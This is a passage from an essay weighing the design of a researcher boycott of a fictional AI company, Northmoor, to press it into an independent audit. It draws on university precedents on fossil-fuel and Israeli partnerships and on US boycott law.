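3. A broad advisory committee considers whether the expected contribution justifies the collaboration.

The committee advises and the dean of the faculty decides.

VU Amsterdam, a separate university, judges the company instead. According to *VU fossil free*, since April 2023 it has ruled out new research partnerships with fossil-fuel companies unless they demonstrably commit to the Paris Agreement. Leiden University combines the two approaches. Its *Statement on collaboration with the fossil fuel industry* (2024) rules out new partnerships with companies that are not committed to the agreement, but makes exceptions for projects that clearly contribute to the energy transition.

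An oil company can meet the University of Amsterdam's criteria by proposing a greener project, without changing the rest of its business. VU Amsterdam gives the company a reason to change, because a real commitment to do so would make it eligible for partnerships again. Screening projects therefore helps a university stay out of harmful work but does little to influence its partner. Even a complete refusal might not have influenced the oil companies much. The University of Amsterdam's collaborations with them brought in about €1.7 million a year, roughly 0.6% of its research budget.

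Belgian universities faced a similar choice in May 2024, when pro-Palestinian activists occupied campus buildings. Muraille (2025) recounts in *Are Committees on Respect for International Law within universities a new threat* that four universities at first rejected a general boycott of Israeli universities and relied instead on their dual-use committees, which check whether civilian research could also have military or other harmful uses. Ghent University and the Université Libre de Bruxelles (ULB) decided to end all institutional collaborations with Israeli universities.

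Muraille, a biologist at ULB who opposes academic boycotts, says the university's decision ended three EU-funded projects, none of which raised any dual-use concern. One studied how certain molecules filter electrons by their spin. But later in the same article, Muraille writes that no EU-funded project with Israeli partners seems to have been interrupted. Either way, ULB's policy covered harmless research that a dual-use committee would have approved.

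Supporters of a complete break reply that harmless projects also help the target. In early 2025, 6,700 members of Belgian universities argued in an open letter that every project benefits the Israeli institution involved. Muraille says a boycott was the norm in Belgium by then. But Delvaux and Delruelle (2026) say in *International Scientific Committees* that their university, Liège, opposed a general boycott and suspended only certain collaborations with partners linked to the Israeli military effort.

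The Northmoor pledge is closest to Leiden's policy. Only the company can end the boycott, which gives it a reason to act, while exemptions for particular projects limit the harm. But exemptions can grow. At Utrecht University, experts had proposed that fossil-fuel partners not yet complying with the Paris Agreement should at least be improving. DUB's *Assessment framework for the fossil fuel industry* reports that the university dropped this test for consortia in which the industry contributes less than 25%. A similar rule for Northmoor would be a mistake, because a company that pays for a tenth of a project may still have access to all the project's results.

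### Can signatories keep doing safety work?

If cautious researchers stop working with Northmoor, less cautious ones may take their places. The boycott would then slow the company only slightly, and fewer people would be there to object to a dangerous experiment. The usual reply is that careful researchers can still do safety work and outside evaluation.

We can test this reply with invented numbers. Suppose 20 university researchers work on Northmoor's capability projects, and each has an independent 10% chance per year of reporting a serious danger that Northmoor's staff would have missed. The chance that at least one of them reports such a danger in a given year is 88%. If all 20 leave and Northmoor replaces 15 of them with people who are half as likely to report a danger, the chance falls to 54%. If eight of those who left continue as evaluators, each still with a 10% chance of reporting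 a danger, it rises to 80%.

The exemption therefore makes up for most of the loss in this example, but only if the evaluators see as much as they did before. If they see less, and each has only a 5% chance of finding a danger, the total chance of finding one is 69%. Northmoor could also retaliate by cutting off the evaluators' access to its models. Signatories couldn't prevent this, though they could publicise it.

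It is also hard to tell safety research from capability research. A tool that finds mistakes in AI-written code would make automated research both safer and faster. Dual-use committees have the same difficulty. Muraille points out that whether a project is dangerous depends on its eventual use, but reviewers can rarely foresee every use before the project is finished. The danger also depends on other technologies, which may change quickly.

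A researcher's good intentions are not enough for an exemption. The pledge allows outside evaluations without prior approval if the evaluators can publish their findings. For other safety research, the panel could adapt Amsterdam's criteria and exempt a project only if it explicitly aims to find or reduce a danger, it needs something only Northmoor has, and the panel expects the gain in safety to outweigh any help with capabilities. The code-checking tool would probably not qualify, because researchers could develop it without Northmoor and it could greatly speed up the company's work.

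UHasselt's *Ethics Committee on Human Rights and Research Security* gives a useful list of what to examine: the research, its likely uses and users, the funder and the partners. A safety project might have an acceptable aim but still fail the review because only Northmoor's product team would use it.

Some of Amsterdam's other rules would also help. The university always publishes its results, and it does not let companies with exclusive licences shelve sustainable research. Northmoor could still use a published safety result to build stronger models, but it wouldn't be the only one to benefit. Amsterdam also states in its agreements that a one-off project does not mean it supports the partner's views. Without such a statement, Northmoor would have good reason to advertise its remaining academic partners as proof that it was careful.

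Some signatories will think the exemption too generous, because almost any safety research can help a company build better models. But if they removed it, they would lose access to the company they are worried about. Erasmus Magazine's *Academic staff* reports that thirty academics at the University of Amsterdam made a similar case against a complete break with fossil-fuel companies, because they considered collaboration with many kinds of private companies necessary for the energy transition. The case for exempting outside evaluation of an AI company is stronger, because outsiders cannot examine Northmoor's unreleased models without its cooperation.

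### How many signatories are enough?

A legal dispute provides unusually good evidence that a small group can win a boycott if the target can't replace it. In 1983 about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., did most of the court-appointed work for defendants too poor to pay. They decided to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. The U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990) reports that about 90% of these lawyers joined the boycott. Hardly anyone else was willing to do the work. Within ten days, senior figures in the court system thought it was close to collapse, and within two weeks the city had raised the fees.

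The lawyers also sought publicity, but an administrative judge found no credible evidence that it had persuaded the city. The Federal Trade Commission attributed the city's concession to the crisis in the courts, so the lawyers seem to have won by withholding their labour.

For this reason, the Northmoor pledge counts only people who have recently done the kind of work they are refusing. Famous supporters could sign a separate statement, which might damage Northmoor's reputation but would not count towards the 80.

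The figure of 80 is a compromise. The company might replace the first 20 or 30 with its own staff or other academics, but replacing two-thirds of its experienced partners at once would be harder. If all 120 had to sign, one person could block the boycott. Real organisers would need to find out how easily the company could replace people before choosing a number.

Even 90% participation would probably hurt Northmoor less than it hurt the city. The city had a constitutional duty to provide lawyers, and new defendants arrived every day. Northmoor could postpone a joint project for months or give it to AI systems.

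### Protecting students and work already begun

Researchers who boycott Northmoor shouldn't harm their students by doing so. A professor with a permanent job can turn down a consultancy without much risk, but a doctoral student may need Northmoor's data to finish a thesis. So only senior researchers can sign. Students could still take internships at Northmoor, and signatories would still write references for them.

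This protection is incomplete, since a professor who refuses a new grant may be unable to pay the next postdoctoral researcher. Departments could help by setting aside money for junior staff who lose funding. Organisers should also avoid publishing the names of people who decline to sign, because doing so could pressure junior colleagues into supporting the boycott.

Continuing existing projects also protects partners who had no part in the dispute. Leiden allows current projects with fossil-fuel companies to finish. The University of Amsterdam's *Initial Recommendations on the supplemental Framework for International Collaborations* (2024) advises reassessing ongoing work only in the most serious circumstances, and considering contracts and harm to partners and funders.

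But this exemption makes the boycott much weaker at first. Suppose joint projects last three years and start at even intervals. If signatories finish their current projects and start no more, one-third of those projects will have ended after a year. If 80 of the 120 researchers sign and each has about the same number of joint projects, Northmoor will have lost only 22% of its joint projects by then, even if it finds no replacements.

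The pledge therefore lets signatories honour existing contracts but not take on new commitments. For example, a signatory would help a student finish a current project but immediately decline a new visiting post. The cut-off is the day the pledge appears, because a later date would encourage Northmoor to sign as many contracts as possible before the boycott began. Organisers who wanted faster results could require signatories to leave any project that has no junior staff, provided their contracts allowed it.

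### What if the work moves to a rival?

Researchers who refuse to work with Northmoor may take their projects to another company. If signatories would have started 30 projects with Northmoor but take 18 of them to rivals that no auditor has examined, the boycott prevents only 12. It would also harm Northmoor while making its rivals more capable.

Research can also move to other countries. Muraille notes that Russian scientists published more work with partners in countries such as China and India after Western universities cut ties with Russia. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) suggests a worse possibility, that scientists frustrated by their exclusion from CERN may now be motivated to do military research, though it gives no figures. Northmoor's researchers might turn to more secretive work if universities shunned them,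 which is another reason to keep meeting them and reviewing their work as colleagues.

A boycott can prevent such shifts by refusing a type of work from any partner. Many German universities have "civil clauses", which commit them to research for civilian and peaceful purposes. A professor at such a university can't get round the rule by switching to another arms company. But these commitments can lose support when governments want more military research. In June 2024 the directors of the DESY physics laboratory opened a discussion about whether to keep its restriction, and opponents of a change started a petition.

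The Northmoor organisers could instead send the same demand to Northmoor and its four main rivals at once. Signatories would promise not to take projects they had refused to any company that had rejected the demand. A company that admitted an auditor could then gain academic partners, and Northmoor could not complain that the organisers had singled it out. If one rival accepted, Northmoor would also find it harder to argue that an audit was impossible.

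Boycotting all five companies immediately would put more pressure on the industry, but it would need many more signatories and might leave some researchers without a suitable partner. The organisers therefore start with Northmoor, which depends most on the people who would sign. They also let each company comply separately, so that the most reluctant can't hold up the others.

This plan can't stop people who haven't signed from moving to a rival, and companies abroad might ignore it. The problem would be worse if the demand required Northmoor to slow down, because unaudited competitors could then overtake it. An audit doesn't have that effect, though Northmoor may fear that the report would reveal its methods. The auditor should be able to leave out technical details, but should state in the report what is missing and why.

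### Who decides that it is over?

The organisers need a small panel to judge whether each new statement from Northmoor is good enough, since they can't ask all 80 signatories every time. Its members should understand AI research and have no financial interest in Northmoor, its rivals or the auditor. The panel should include people who didn't sign, because the signatories have taken a side.

The panel would check that Northmoor did not choose the auditor alone, that the auditor had access to staff, code and computing records, and that the report covered every item in the demand. The panel would not judge whether the findings were reassuring. Northmoor would therefore know exactly what it had to do, and the boycott would be more likely to end if Northmoor conceded.

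Universities differ in how much power they give such a body. Muraille reports that at ULB, a committee makes confidential recommendations, which the rector can reject. The Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), a separate institution, is stricter. Under its *Ethics and International Collaboration Procedure*, VUB will not sign a project's contracts if the researchers ignore its ethics committee's advice. The Northmoor panel's decision should also be binding, but the panel should publish its reasons so that the boycotters don't demand more openness from the company than they offer themselves.

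A twelve-month limit makes the pledge easier to sign because nobody is promising to stay away indefinitely, but Northmoor might try to wait out the boycott. The possibility of renewal makes waiting riskier for the company, and at the six-month review the panel can tell signatories whether Northmoor is negotiating seriously. If fewer than 80 people renew, the boycott ends and the organisers should admit that it failed.

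The organisers also need to decide beforehand what to do about a partial concession. The Washington lawyers had wanted $55 an hour for time in court and $45 for other work. They went back to work for $35 and the mayor's promise to support the higher rates later. The Northmoor signatories could suspend the boycott when the auditor starts work with full access, and resume it if the company obstructs the audit. They should not suspend it for a promise to hire an auditor later.

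### What US law allows

American researchers have considerable freedom to boycott for political reasons. The leading case began in 1966, when Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, stopped buying from white merchants to press demands for racial equality. The merchants sued, and a Mississippi court held the boycotters liable for seven years of lost business. In 1982 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott.

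The protection covered efforts to persuade people through social pressure, including reading aloud the names of those who broke the boycott. It did not cover violence, but people could not be liable merely for belonging to a group in which others had been violent. Similarly, a Northmoor signatory should not be liable just because another supporter threatened the company's staff.

The Washington lawyers had no such protection. They argued that higher fees would give poor defendants better representation, and the Supreme Court was willing to assume this. It still ruled that the boycott broke antitrust law, because its immediate aim was "an economic advantage for those who agreed to participate". The boycott also expressed a political message, but that did not make it legal.

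Like the residents of Port Gibson, the Northmoor researchers want to change how a company behaves, but like the lawyers, they would be withholding professional services. Their case is strongest if they ask for nothing for themselves. They should not demand research grants or free computing power, and no signatory should own or work for the auditing firm. Even a request for free access to Northmoor's models could look like an economic benefit.

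The organisers should also refuse money from Northmoor's rivals, which could profit from the boycott. If they approach several companies, they should ask each separately, because an agreement among the companies to restrict their research could raise antitrust problems of its own.

A court might still not protect people who boycott risky AI work. In the Mississippi case, the Supreme Court emphasised that the boycotters were seeking constitutional rights to equality, and a demand for an AI audit has no such basis. The Court also left open whether narrowly written laws could restrict some boycotts.

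The law on boycotts is still developing. In March, a federal judge in Dallas rejected X Corp's antitrust claim against advertisers it accused of an illegal boycott (Reuters, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*, 2026). One reason, according to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*, was that X had not alleged that the advertisers meant to help one of its rivals. X has appealed. *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* (Yun, August 2026) argues that a boycott can cause antitrust injury even if none of the target's competitors takes part. If the appeal court agrees, Northmoor might find it easier to sue.

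Contracts restrict researchers more directly. The First Amendment limits what governments and courts can do, but it does not release a professor from an agreement to finish a study. The agreement is often between the company and the university, so a professor who walks out could put the university in breach. This is another reason to refuse only new work. Signatories would also have to respect any confidentiality agreements, and the organisers should consult a lawyer before they publish the pledge.

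In Europe, academic freedom has more explicit legal protection. Delvaux and Delruelle cite Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. This protection could help both a professor who refuses to work with Northmoor and a colleague who wants to continue. Liège therefore reviews contracts that bind the university but leaves individual researchers free to write papers together or attend conferences. ULB drew the same line in March 2025, when it declined a new partnership with the University of Rwanda but did not restrict its academics' personal contacts there. A European version of the Northmoor pledge should likewise bind only the people who sign it.
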